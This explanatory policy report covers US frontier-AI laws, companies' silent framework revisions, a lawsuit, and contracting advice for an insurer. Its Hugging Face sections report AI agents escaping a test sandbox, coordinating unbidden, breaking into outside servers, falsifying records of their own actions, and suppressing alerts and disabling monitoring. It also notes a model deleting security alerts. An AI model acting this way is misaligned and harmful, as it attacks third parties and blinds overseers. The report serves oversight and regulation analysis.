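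OpenAI conceded that its wording was "ambiguous". In a note in the system card, it explained what it had meant and promised to clarify the wording in future versions of the framework. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed.

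OpenAI's defense depends heavily on its reading of the framework. The company wrote in the card that it monitored internal use of the model only after the fact, and that this would not be an adequate safeguard against the risks of internal use. That comes close to admitting that it lacked such safeguards, so OpenAI would find it difficult to argue that it complied if the framework did require them.

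The claim about autonomy is also open to question. OpenAI had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes and its staff's judgment. Elsewhere in the card, it wrote that the model's hacking results suggested improved autonomy over long tasks. The US government's testers saw the model make progress after tens of hours of work. This does not prove that the model had the level of autonomy OpenAI had in mind, because the company had not set a threshold. But OpenAI did not apply the caution it had used for hacking, where it treated the model as high risk because it could not rule that out. It treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of it.

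The complaint shows that publication can expose a possible violation within days, but a prosecutor would still have much to prove. SB 53 does not specify who decides what an unclear promise means, and a court might hesitate to penalize a developer for breaking a rule that could reasonably be read two ways. The act's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith would not resolve this ambiguity, because it covers false statements rather than failure to follow a framework.

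California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, according to Nolan. The state sued OpenAI in November 2026, but over the Hugging Face break-in.

A similar complaint would be harder to bring today because the framework OpenAI designated in May for SB 53 does not require specific internal safeguards once a model reaches a given level of hacking ability.

### How developers revise their promises

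OpenAI promised to fix its wording in a later version, but readers can easily miss such changes. SB 53 requires a company to justify a material change, which is different from listing every change. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how much readers could learn from companies' own explanations of their revisions.

Zhu collected every public version that could be found of 12 developers' safety frameworks. Seven developers had published more than one version. From these, Zhu chose 12 pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them, including those that first appeared in the later version. A change counted as material if it affected, for example, what the commitment covered, what triggered it, how binding it was or what had to happen as a result. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's explanation would learn of each change and its direction.

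Three changes from the study illustrate the method:

| Change to the framework | Company's explanation | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Meta replaced a ban on releasing "high"-risk models with permission to release them if safeguards reduce the risk enough | Described the change | Announced |
| Microsoft reduced its discussions of how to improve the framework from every six months to every twelve | Mentioned "adjusting" the schedule, without a direction | Partially announced |
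| OpenAI turned a promise to keep enabling outside research and government access into an option | Did not mention it | Silent |

Under the strict standard, a change is identified only if it is fully announced, so two of these three changes count as unidentified. Under the lenient standard, a vague mention is enough, so only OpenAI's change counts as unidentified.

The full results were similar. Companies had published explanations for eight of the 12 revisions, which contained 392 material changes. Of these changes, 252 (64 percent) were unidentified under the strict standard and 118 (30 percent) under the lenient one. xAI made the other four revisions and had published no explanation for any of them.

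Zhu also found that 75 percent of traced changes weakened or removed a commitment, or moved it to another document. This figure leaves out 173 new commitments, and including them would lower the share to just under half. Some companies were therefore adding commitments while loosening old ones. Meta, for example, added 57 in a single revision.

Under the strict standard, changelogs failed to identify 70 percent of weakened commitments and 52 percent of strengthened ones. Under the lenient standard, the figures were 33 and 30 percent. Companies were about equally likely to omit either kind of change, but they were more likely to describe a weakening vaguely. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive. The vagueness could be deliberate, or the staff who write changelogs may be more interested in what they have added.

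A version of Claude coded the changes first, and Zhu then reviewed the doubtful cases. Claude models also carried out the reliability checks, so no second person coded the changes independently. Two of these models often disagreed with Zhu about whether a change was fully or only partially announced, and agreement was below the usual minimum even for tentative conclusions. Between an earlier round of coding and the final one, the lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 percent, while the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 percent. The strict figure is therefore safer to quote. Claude was also judging its own developer's disclosures, which could have biased the results, although Anthropic did not come out especially well.

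Anthropic published a redline, a copy with every edit marked, for five revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Zhu left these revisions out of the main rates because a redline shows every change by definition. But Anthropic did not publish one for its largest revision, in February 2026, which contained 86 material changes. In its long announcement, Anthropic explained why it was dropping firm promises to pause development unilaterally, but did not mention that it had also dropped a promise to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

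Anthropic's legally required Frontier Compliance Framework is harder to check than its voluntary policy. Zhu reports that the company revised the framework three times between March and July 2026, and that the earlier versions were no longer on its website. The changelog lists several risk thresholds as "revised" but doesn't indicate whether models would now reach them sooner or later.

Of the possible violations in Zhu's data, xAI's is the clearest. On June 30, 2026, the company published a new framework with 44 material changes, 24 of which weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. The previous version required a model to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK before release. The new one has only general criteria for acceptable risk. SB 53 requires developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change, but Zhu found no explanation of the revision.

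Zhu does not accuse xAI of breaking the law, and the company may have published a justification that the search missed. But a prosecutor would find it far easier to establish whether a document exists than to establish what OpenAI meant by an ambiguous sentence.

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and its direction, and suggests that a redline would satisfy this duty. Companies can produce a redline automatically, so this would take them very little effort. New York's DIGIT office might be able to require one by regulation. Readers can still miss an important change among trivial ones in a redline of a long document, so the list would be more useful to most of them.

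### What companies could disclose about internal use

SB 53 doesn't specify what developers' confidential summaries of internal-use risk must contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, April 2026) proposes a list. The list would apply to models that do sensitive work inside a company, such as AI research or maintaining its core systems, even if customers can also use them.

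The proposed disclosures fall into four groups:

- capabilities, including scores on tests of AI research ability and the share of the company's internal computing that these models use
- usage, including how long models work without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews
- safeguards, including whether staff have tried to make a model fool its monitors
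- governance, including who has access and which uses the company prohibits.

Some of these would be awkward to publish. Disclosing a sudden increase in computing for internal models, for example, could alert competitors to a new project and push them to speed up their own. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing summaries and sending the details to regulators or trusted evaluators. They also suggest that companies report test scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first.

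The proposal would make the confidential summaries easier to compare, and a regulator could adopt much of it without deciding how much risk is acceptable. Its weakness, which other disclosure rules share, is that the company would still supply the numbers.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for regular risk reports and external review. METR reviewed the August report and disputed its numbers in November 2026, finding that it understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

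METR used internal data to make its own estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research probably caused most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

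On November 10, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had reached its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models.

An underestimate does not necessarily violate SB 53. Anthropic prepared the risk report under its voluntary policy, so the attorney general would probably have to rely on the ban on false or misleading statements. The state would need to show that a claim about the speed of research was materially misleading about catastrophic risk. Anthropic could reply that it had made a reasonable, good-faith estimate of something experts find hard to measure.

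The Midas Project could build its case by comparing one published OpenAI document with another. METR needed Anthropic's cooperation because it was checking a published claim against what was happening inside the company. SB 53 doesn't give evaluators or the attorney general a routine right to such internal data. Illinois auditors will have some access from 2028, but for now a company that doubts its own figures can choose not to invite outsiders to check them.

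## The Hugging Face break-in and the limits of incident reporting

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told them to attack another company. SB 53 had been in force for six months, but California officials concluded that it did not require OpenAI to report the incident.

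### What happened and when

OpenAI ran the agents with weaker safeguards than its public products have because it wanted to measure their full capabilities. Between July 10 and 13, the agents gained access to dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack. SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer deploys a model, so OpenAI did not have to publish one for this model.

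Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) give the main dates:

- In the week of July 13, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it.
- On July 16 it told the public, without knowing whose agents were responsible. It had also reported the attack to law enforcement.
- On July 19 a security alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents' activity, and the next day they connected it to Hugging Face.
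- On July 21 OpenAI disclosed its involvement.
- On August 26 OpenAI and a team of outside investigators published separate reports.

OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first statement that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. That is accurate but flattering to OpenAI, since the alert came three days after Hugging Face announced the attack.

OpenAI also missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not know about the messages or understand what they meant. The company resumed its hacking tests within days.

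The outside investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents meant to work separately had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could examine, June 26 to July 13. That period excluded earlier incidents during training and most of the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own research systems, which lasted until July 19. The investigators did not assess how OpenAI had handled the incident or what it planned to change.

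Some of the agents' messages were missing from the data. The rest was so long that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though the investigators wrote that, apart from the removals noted in the report, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to AI models.

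Wijk and colleagues also disclosed that they worried a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders to investigate, and that this worry affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stood by their conclusions, but investigators with a legal right of access would have had less reason to worry.

### Why SB 53 did not require a report

State officials said on August 10 that the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. That judgment is easy to defend for three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident but harder to defend for the fourth.

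The first kind occurs when someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authorization and this results in death or bodily injury. The public accounts do not mention any theft of a frontier model's weights, and the attack injured nobody.

The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The agents' behavior fits part of the definition, because they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But nothing suggests that the harm to Hugging Face came close to the law's threshold for a catastrophe.

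The third kind is loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI had plainly lost control of its agents, so the break-in would have qualified if it had killed or injured someone. The July 2025 version of the bill also covered loss of control that caused property damage, and SB 53 counts intangible property as property. Hugging Face had to rebuild compromised machines and replace credentials, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in under the earlier wording.

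The fourth kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, does not require an injury. The deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, and it does not count if it occurs during what the California Legislature calls "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. This reading is too broad, because the exclusion appears only in the fourth category and its phrase "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, so an agent that also deceived OpenAI was arguably outside the exclusion.

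There is some evidence of deception. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7 percent of the records evaluated contained successful falsifications, all on a small scale. A developer uses these records to monitor its models as well as to score tests, and the law does not distinguish between reasons for deception. Both points weigh against a reply OpenAI could make, that the agents were trying to fool the test's automatic scoring and not its security staff.

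Whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk is also uncertain. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", which suggests it learned something alarming about its models. A lawyer for the company would answer that falsifying a few records to pass a test is far less serious than causing 50 deaths.

The state therefore had at least a plausible argument for requiring a report under the fourth category. Officials may have considered this argument and found the evidence too weak. They announced their view 16 days before the investigators published their findings on falsified records, but they may have had information that the public did not.

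Hugging Face could itself have reported the attack through the state's portal. But the state does not have to review reports from the public, and Hugging Face did not know at first that a frontier developer was involved.

### Other laws and bills

New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in effect in July, and the FRONTIER Act was introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The table applies each law or bill to the same facts as if it had been in force.

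| Law or bill | Would OpenAI have had to report? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | Same answer as in California | Uses California's definition of an incident |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Probably the same answer | Largely repeats the earlier state laws |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Probably yes, within 72 hours | Covers loss of control even if nobody is hurt |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Doubtful | Excludes events during structured testing |
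| California's vetoed SB 1047 | Probably yes, within 72 hours | Covered models acting without a user's request if this demonstrably raised the risk of listed harms |

New York's shorter deadline would not have mattered if the break-in did not count as an incident. OpenAI would have met even that deadline for the attack on Hugging Face, because the company went public a day after making the connection.

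The AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill from Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas), would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models on the orders of the secretary of homeland security. DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the sponsors cited the break-in as an example of the danger, but that their bill requires reports only of events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The draft was dated July 13, before either company had disclosed the break-in.

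Its list of reportable events is otherwise broader than SB 53's and includes loss of control, a model hiding its actions from monitoring, and incidents that cause at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. A court would have to decide whether agents were still in "structured testing" once they had entered another company's servers. It would be strange if they were, because Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in a test.

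Exempting tests makes sense because developers deliberately provoke bad behavior to study it, and requiring them to report it every time they succeeded would punish the most thorough testers. An exemption that ended when a model affected anyone outside the test would still protect this work without excusing a real attack.

### Should more incidents be reportable?

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, defended the law in July, telling KQED that he had worked with Governor Newsom on a bill that would be "meaningful and impactful" and that Newsom would sign. By September he was emphasizing what the state had given up by not adopting the original bill, SB 1047. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener thought Newsom should have accepted that bill, which Wiener says would have applied to the break-in.

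Wiener is probably right about reporting, but it is less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. Its ban on using dangerous models exempted evaluation, which is what OpenAI was doing. The bill's safety protocol and annual audit might have exposed weaknesses in the test environment, but neither would have guaranteed that anyone noticed the agents' escape.

State officials defended the narrower rule by arguing that not every cyber incident should be reportable. They have a point, since large technology companies deal with intrusions and security mistakes constantly, and an agency flooded with trivial reports might overlook a serious one. In its own review, OpenAI found a few cases in other evaluations where models had used login details exposed online to enter accounts on outside services. Some of these may have done little or no harm.

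But the state could have required a report on the Hugging Face break-in without requiring one for every minor security problem. A rule could cover only cases in which a frontier model escapes its developer's control and enters someone else's system without permission. SB 53's reports are short and confidential, so filing one would be a small burden on a developer. The legislature also wrote in the act's findings that reporting should help the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. The break-in was evidence of such capabilities, even though it injured nobody.

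A broader rule might have been most useful in May. If OpenAI had been required to report the first unauthorized internet access within 15 days, the state could have known about it a month before the attack. The state might not have acted, because the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company stop a test. But the office could have asked questions, and someone at OpenAI would have had to explain the agents' behavior to people outside the team that first saw it.

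Mandatory reporting also addresses a problem that voluntary disclosure cannot. Outsiders cannot tell whether a developer that has announced no incidents has better controls, has weaker models or is less open about its failures. In July, KQED noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures, and that the others' silence did not prove they had had none. Meta disclosed an incident soon afterward.

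Even a required report would not have informed the public or Hugging Face, because SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential and does not require anyone to warn victims. OpenAI itself contacted Hugging Face and the owners of other affected services.

### OpenAI's request for a stronger SB 53

On August 21 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed the year before. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, describes OpenAI as the first major AI lab to seek changes to the law. The company wanted developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. It defined these as conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and expose its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

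OpenAI's definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but it is narrow and seems to follow the facts of that attack closely. A model that shut down a hospital's computers without reading any confidential data might fall outside it. The agents' attack on OpenAI's own research systems would also fall outside it because OpenAI is not a third party, although the request for stronger cybersecurity could address such cases separately.

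More importantly, OpenAI's request would require developers to take a specific precaution, monitoring models in training, whereas SB 53 mostly lets them decide how to manage their risks. To inform the state, an amendment would also have to require developers to report what they find, but press accounts of the request focus on monitoring.

*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems, on a common suspicion about such requests. He said that expensive new rules could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors, but accepted that the protections might be necessary. OpenAI itself had told Newsom in 2025 that early-stage companies often could not absorb compliance costs.

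The competition argument is weaker here than for a general AI law. A start-up that can pay to train a frontier model can probably pay for monitoring. Legislators could also limit the new duty to large developers. But OpenAI had by then committed to better monitoring, so a law that imposed the same cost on its rivals would suit it commercially.

The legislature does not appear to have amended the definition since. OpenAI made its request ten days before the legislature's deadline for passing most bills that year, so any serious attempt would have to wait until 2027.

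### The other states' letter

On August 3, 15 state attorneys general, led by Brenna Bird of Iowa, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, even though none of their states has a frontier transparency law. They said that OpenAI might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They told the company to preserve evidence, including records of earlier incidents, and to protect employees who reported wrongdoing.

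The attorneys general also asked OpenAI to stop all internal tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that they were safe to run. Stopping them would have prevented another escape from such a test while OpenAI complied. It would also have left the company knowing less about what its new models could do, and SB 53 expects large developers to test for dangerous abilities. Requiring a more secure test environment instead would let the testing continue.

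### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, in San Francisco Superior Court. The state alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

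The 31-page complaint makes two claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The first is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and allowed agents to enter other organizations' systems without permission. Besides Hugging Face, the complaint cites incidents involving software repositories, websites and government databases. One of these, in June 2026, involved non-public data from Australian government websites.

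OpenAI's safety statements could turn a security failure into a case of deception. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict controls and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the complaint also cites OpenAI's later announcement, in October, that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

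To prove this part of the case, the state must identify particular statements and show that they were misleading when OpenAI made them. That would be easier to show for a promise of "strict controls" if OpenAI's staff already knew in May that agents were reaching the internet. OpenAI could respond that a control can be strict and still fail, or that the people who wrote the statement did not know what one research team had seen.

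The second claim is public nuisance, which means conduct that unreasonably interferes with a community or a considerable number of people. Polluting a river is a traditional example. California argues that OpenAI's unsafe testing threatens businesses, public institutions and internet users, and that this potential harm outweighs the testing's social value.

The nuisance claim may be the harder one. Courts have accepted nuisance suits over widespread harms such as lead paint in homes, but most of the harm here is a risk of future attacks. The state responds that the Hugging Face break-in was part of a pattern. It alleges that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). That figure is a count of losses of control,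 not cyberattacks, and some of the incidents may have been minor.

The figure also shows how little the state learned from SB 53's reporting rule. Losing control of an agent is not reportable by itself, so Bonta's office obtained the number by investigating. The state says it still lacks details of dozens of the incidents, and it accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its questions and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

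### What the state wants and how OpenAI replied

California wants a court order that would make OpenAI change its practices. The changes would include monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The state also wants OpenAI to return money or property it gained through unfair competition, give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay civil penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation.

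The two named defendants are OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The total could be much larger if the court counted misleading statements separately, or counted each statement once for every person it misled. For a company of OpenAI's size, the court order would probably matter more than the penalties.

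Neither of the complaint's two claims is brought under SB 53, even though that law has its own ban on misleading statements, with a penalty of up to $1 million. The state could have cited a violation of SB 53 as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law, but detailed press accounts of the complaint do not mention one.

The older, more general law has some advantages for the state. Under SB 53's narrower ban, California might have had to prove that OpenAI's assurances about its test environment concerned catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could have invoked the exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith. SB 53 also authorizes a penalty but not an order to improve security. Under the older law, Bonta is asking a court to impose the kind of precautions the legislature left out of SB 53.

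The choice could also let the case proceed if Congress passes the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which would displace much of SB 53 but leave general laws such as the Unfair Competition Law in place.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". He told the Associated Press that since the break-in OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep working with the attorney general's office.

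NPR reports that Anthropic and Meta have also found that their AI systems hacked into places they should not have. This may help OpenAI argue that it took the same care as its competitors, but it would not rebut the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions. An industry-wide problem also strengthens the case for a reporting rule that applies to every developer.

Until such a rule exists, a competitor's lawyers may conclude from the suit that it is safer to disclose less, because California cites many findings that OpenAI did not have to publish. A legal duty to report would remove that choice for the incidents it covered.

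## A company that buys access to a frontier model

Larkfield Mutual, an invented insurer, sells car and home insurance in California, Colorado, Illinois and New York. In October 2026 it starts using Alder 2, the model from the imaginary developer Alder, to help settle claims. Larkfield buys access to the model through a cloud provider and has not retrained it. For each claim, Alder 2 reads the policy, the photographs and the repair estimates, writes a summary, and recommends that a human adjuster pay, reduce or refuse the claim.

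The frontier laws place no duty on Larkfield because it only uses another company's model. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that the RAISE Act places no duty even on a company that builds its own application on the model or reaches it through an API (a connection between one company's software and another's). Larkfield doesn't have to write a framework, register or report incidents, even if the model gets many claims wrong.

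Larkfield can't enforce the laws either. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates no right for private parties to sue over violations, but it leaves existing rights in place, so Larkfield could still sue over a broken contract. The act also lets a large developer argue that someone else, possibly a customer, was responsible for harm from a critical safety incident.

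### What the published documents can answer

Larkfield can read Alder's published framework and transparency report. Alder wrote them for regulators and the public, but most of the items are relevant to a purchasing decision.

| What Alder publishes | Question it helps Larkfield answer |
|---|---|
| Intended uses | Did the developer design the model for work like claims handling? |
| Restrictions on use | Must a person review each decision, and could Alder cut Larkfield off? |
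| Supported languages | Can the model handle a claim written in Spanish? |
| Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | How much access to Larkfield's systems is it safe to give the model? |
| Involvement of outside evaluators | Does all the evidence of safety come from the seller? |
| Changes to the framework | Is the supplier becoming more or less careful? |
| The framework's test for a "substantially modified" model | Which updates will lead to a new report? |

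The risk summaries look least relevant to an insurer, since a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons doesn't measure how well it handles car damage. The results on hacking and loss of control matter more, especially if Larkfield later lets the model open customer records or send payments by itself. After reading how GPT-5.3-Codex used a stray key and deleted security alerts in OpenAI's test, an insurer would keep passwords out of any file the model can open, store activity logs where the model can't change them, and require a person to approve large payments.

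The section on outside evaluators may be only a sentence long, so Larkfield should ask who the evaluators were, how long they had for testing, and whether they tested the version it is buying. An evaluation of an earlier version is weaker evidence.

Larkfield can also ask Alder whether the security commitment it weakened in October affects Larkfield's data. It may not, because this part of a framework concerns the security of unreleased model weights, but a supplier that can't explain the change is a riskier choice.

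The last row of the table depends on whether a modification is substantial, which Alder will probably judge by its effect on catastrophic risk. An update could make Alder 2 more likely to flag handwritten receipts and change thousands of claim recommendations without increasing that risk, so Alder might not have to publish a new report.

### What the buyer still doesn't know

The frontier laws don't require Alder to disclose how accurately its model settles claims. Larkfield has to measure that itself, for example by running Alder 2 on a random sample of 1,000 closed claims that experienced adjusters have checked. If the model makes the wrong recommendation on 60 of them, its error rate in the sample is 6 percent, and its true rate is probably between about 4.5 and 7.5 percent. For a company with 200,000 claims a year, a 6 percent rate means 12,000 wrong recommendations for adjusters to catch.

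Bias is harder to measure because each group of customers needs its own sample. If only 100 of the test claims were in Spanish, the margin of error for that group would be nearly five percentage points in either direction, too wide to show whether Spanish speakers fare slightly worse. Larkfield could also submit each claim twice, once in English and once in Spanish, and count how often the recommendation changes. This needs fewer claims because both versions contain the same facts.

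The transparency report also doesn't have to explain what happens to Larkfield's data. Claim files contain medical records and bank details, so Larkfield needs to know where and for how long the cloud provider stores them, and whether anyone trains models on them.

The most awkward gap for a customer like Larkfield is in incident reporting. When Alder's engineers discovered in November that the model had been hiding actions from monitoring, Alder had to tell the state in confidence. The law gives Larkfield no right to be told, even though its claims tool runs on the same model.

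However, the confidentiality rule applies only to the state's copy of the report. It does not stop Alder from warning its customers, so a contract can require Alder to warn them.

### What developers promise in their standard terms

In their standard business terms from 2025, Anthropic promised not to train models on business customers' content, and OpenAI promised not to do so unless the customer agreed. In their data-processing terms, both companies also promised to notify customers of breaches of their personal data.

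Both developers promised very little about the quality of the answers. They made the customer responsible for checking whether an answer suited its purpose, and for using human review where appropriate. They also generally capped their liability at what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. If Larkfield paid $300,000 a year on these terms and the model's mistakes cost it $5 million, it could normally recover no more than $300,000.

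Both developers also restricted insurance uses. Anthropic's usage policy listed insurance claims processing as a high-risk use. When such a use directly affected consumers, a qualified professional had to review the model's recommendation, and the company had to disclose that it was using AI. OpenAI's policy banned customers from automating high-stakes insurance decisions without human review. An insurer that let either developer's model refuse claims by itself would have risked losing access.

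Notice of changes was less consistent. Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, though cloud providers could set different dates. Neither developer's standard terms gave customers a clear right to be told about a critical safety incident that didn't involve their own data.

Both companies revise these documents, and large customers negotiate their own versions, so a buyer should save the terms in force on the day it signs. Larkfield also has to read its cloud provider's terms, because its main contract is with that provider and may not include every promise Alder makes to direct customers.

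### Filling the gaps

Larkfield can deal with each gap partly by contract and partly through its own practices. The numbers below are starting points for negotiation, not legal requirements.

| Gap | Contract term to ask for | What Larkfield can do itself |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Notice within 72 hours of discovery, and updates as the developer learns more | Decide in advance who can switch off the claims tool |
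| Changes to the model | 30 days' notice, with the old version still available during that time | Rerun the test on 1,000 claims |
| Compliance with the framework | A summary of each outside audit, and answers about any failures it found | Check whether the audit covered the model in use |
| Loss of the model | 90 days' notice of retirement | Keep a second model and a manual process ready |
| Framework revisions | An email with a marked-up copy | Save a dated copy every month and compare it with the last one |

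The incident clause needs its own definition of an incident. If Larkfield copied the definition in SB 53, Alder would rarely have to send a notice. State officials did not apply that definition even to the Hugging Face break-in. A more useful clause would cover any case in which the model enters a system without permission, disables logging or hides its actions. Alder's lawyers would object that its researchers routinely provoke such behavior in tests. The parties could exclude tests that affect no outside system and reveal no weakness in the product Larkfield uses.

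Larkfield's contract could require the cloud provider to forward any notice from Alder within 24 hours, but this would help only if Alder has agreed to send the provider one. The insurer should ask both companies who would tell it about an incident, preferably before signing.

The 30 days' notice of a model change gives Larkfield time to repeat its test. Suppose the error rate rises from 6 to 9 percent after an update. At 200,000 claims a year, that means 6,000 more wrong recommendations, so Larkfield may prefer to stay on the old version or change its instructions to the model before switching. The old version's behavior could still change, because a developer can change the safety filters around a model without changing the model itself.

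Until Illinois's audit requirement begins in 2028, Larkfield can ask for the results of any voluntary review. After that, it can read the published audit documents without a contract, so the clause would mainly help it get answers about the redacted parts.

A fallback model should come from a different developer, since one incident could lead Alder to withdraw several of its models. Larkfield should test it on the same 1,000 claims, because instructions written for one model often work less well on another. Renting both models from the same cloud provider would be convenient, but an outage there would leave Larkfield with neither, so it also needs adjusters who can settle claims without AI.

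Enforcement of SB 53 itself is unlikely to interrupt a company's access to a model, because no official can use the law to switch one off. Mondaq's *Senate Bill 53* warns businesses that enforcement actions against AI vendors could disrupt their services, but a technical failure, a routine retirement or a developer's own decision to suspend a model is a more realistic reason to have a fallback.

Someone at Larkfield has to compare the versions of Alder's framework because Zhu found that companies' own explanations leave out many material changes. The insurer needs to keep its own copies because old versions can disappear from a developer's website. The comparison should take a few minutes a month with ordinary software, plus an occasional hour with a lawyer.

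Larkfield could also ask Alder to promise in the contract that its published framework and transparency report are accurate and that it will follow the framework. A violation would then be a breach of contract as well as a matter for the attorney general. Alder is unlikely to accept unlimited damages, but it might let Larkfield leave without paying for the rest of the term.

An insurer that spends $300,000 a year won't get everything on this list. It should start by asking for things that take Alder almost no work, such as adding an address to an email list for notices Alder already writes. Federal agencies have an advantage because purchasing rules specify which documents to obtain. Larkfield could try to gain a similar advantage by agreeing with other insurers on a standard list of requests. It can carry out its internal checks even if Alder refuses every request.

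### Colorado's law on automated decisions

Some other laws do apply to companies that use AI. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027, and replaces the 2024 law that xAI and the Justice Department challenged in court. The new law is lighter. It drops the requirements for risk management programs and annual impact assessments, according to *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026).

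The act regulates "automated decision-making technology", meaning technology that processes personal data to produce output people use to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. The act has no compute threshold, so it can apply to a small scoring program as well as a frontier model. Its main duties apply when the output materially influences an important decision in one of seven fields, including employment, lending, housing and insurance.

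The act excludes tools used solely to summarize a file for human review, so a version of Larkfield's tool that only wrote summaries would fall outside it. A version that recommended refusing a claim would not be excluded, because the act lists claims adjudication as part of insurance.

The act may still cover the tool even if an adjuster reviews its recommendations. Under the October draft of the state's rules, described in Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), a recommendation is presumed to have influenced a decision if the adjuster reviewed it and made a decision consistent with it. The company could rebut this by showing, for example, that the adjuster had independently analyzed the main evidence and had the authority to decide otherwise. That would be hard to show if the adjuster clicks "agree" on 300 claims a day.

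However, the act counts an insurer's insurance business as compliant if the insurer is subject to Colorado's separate statute on insurers' use of outside data and algorithms. Larkfield probably qualifies, so it would not have to give claimants the act's notices.

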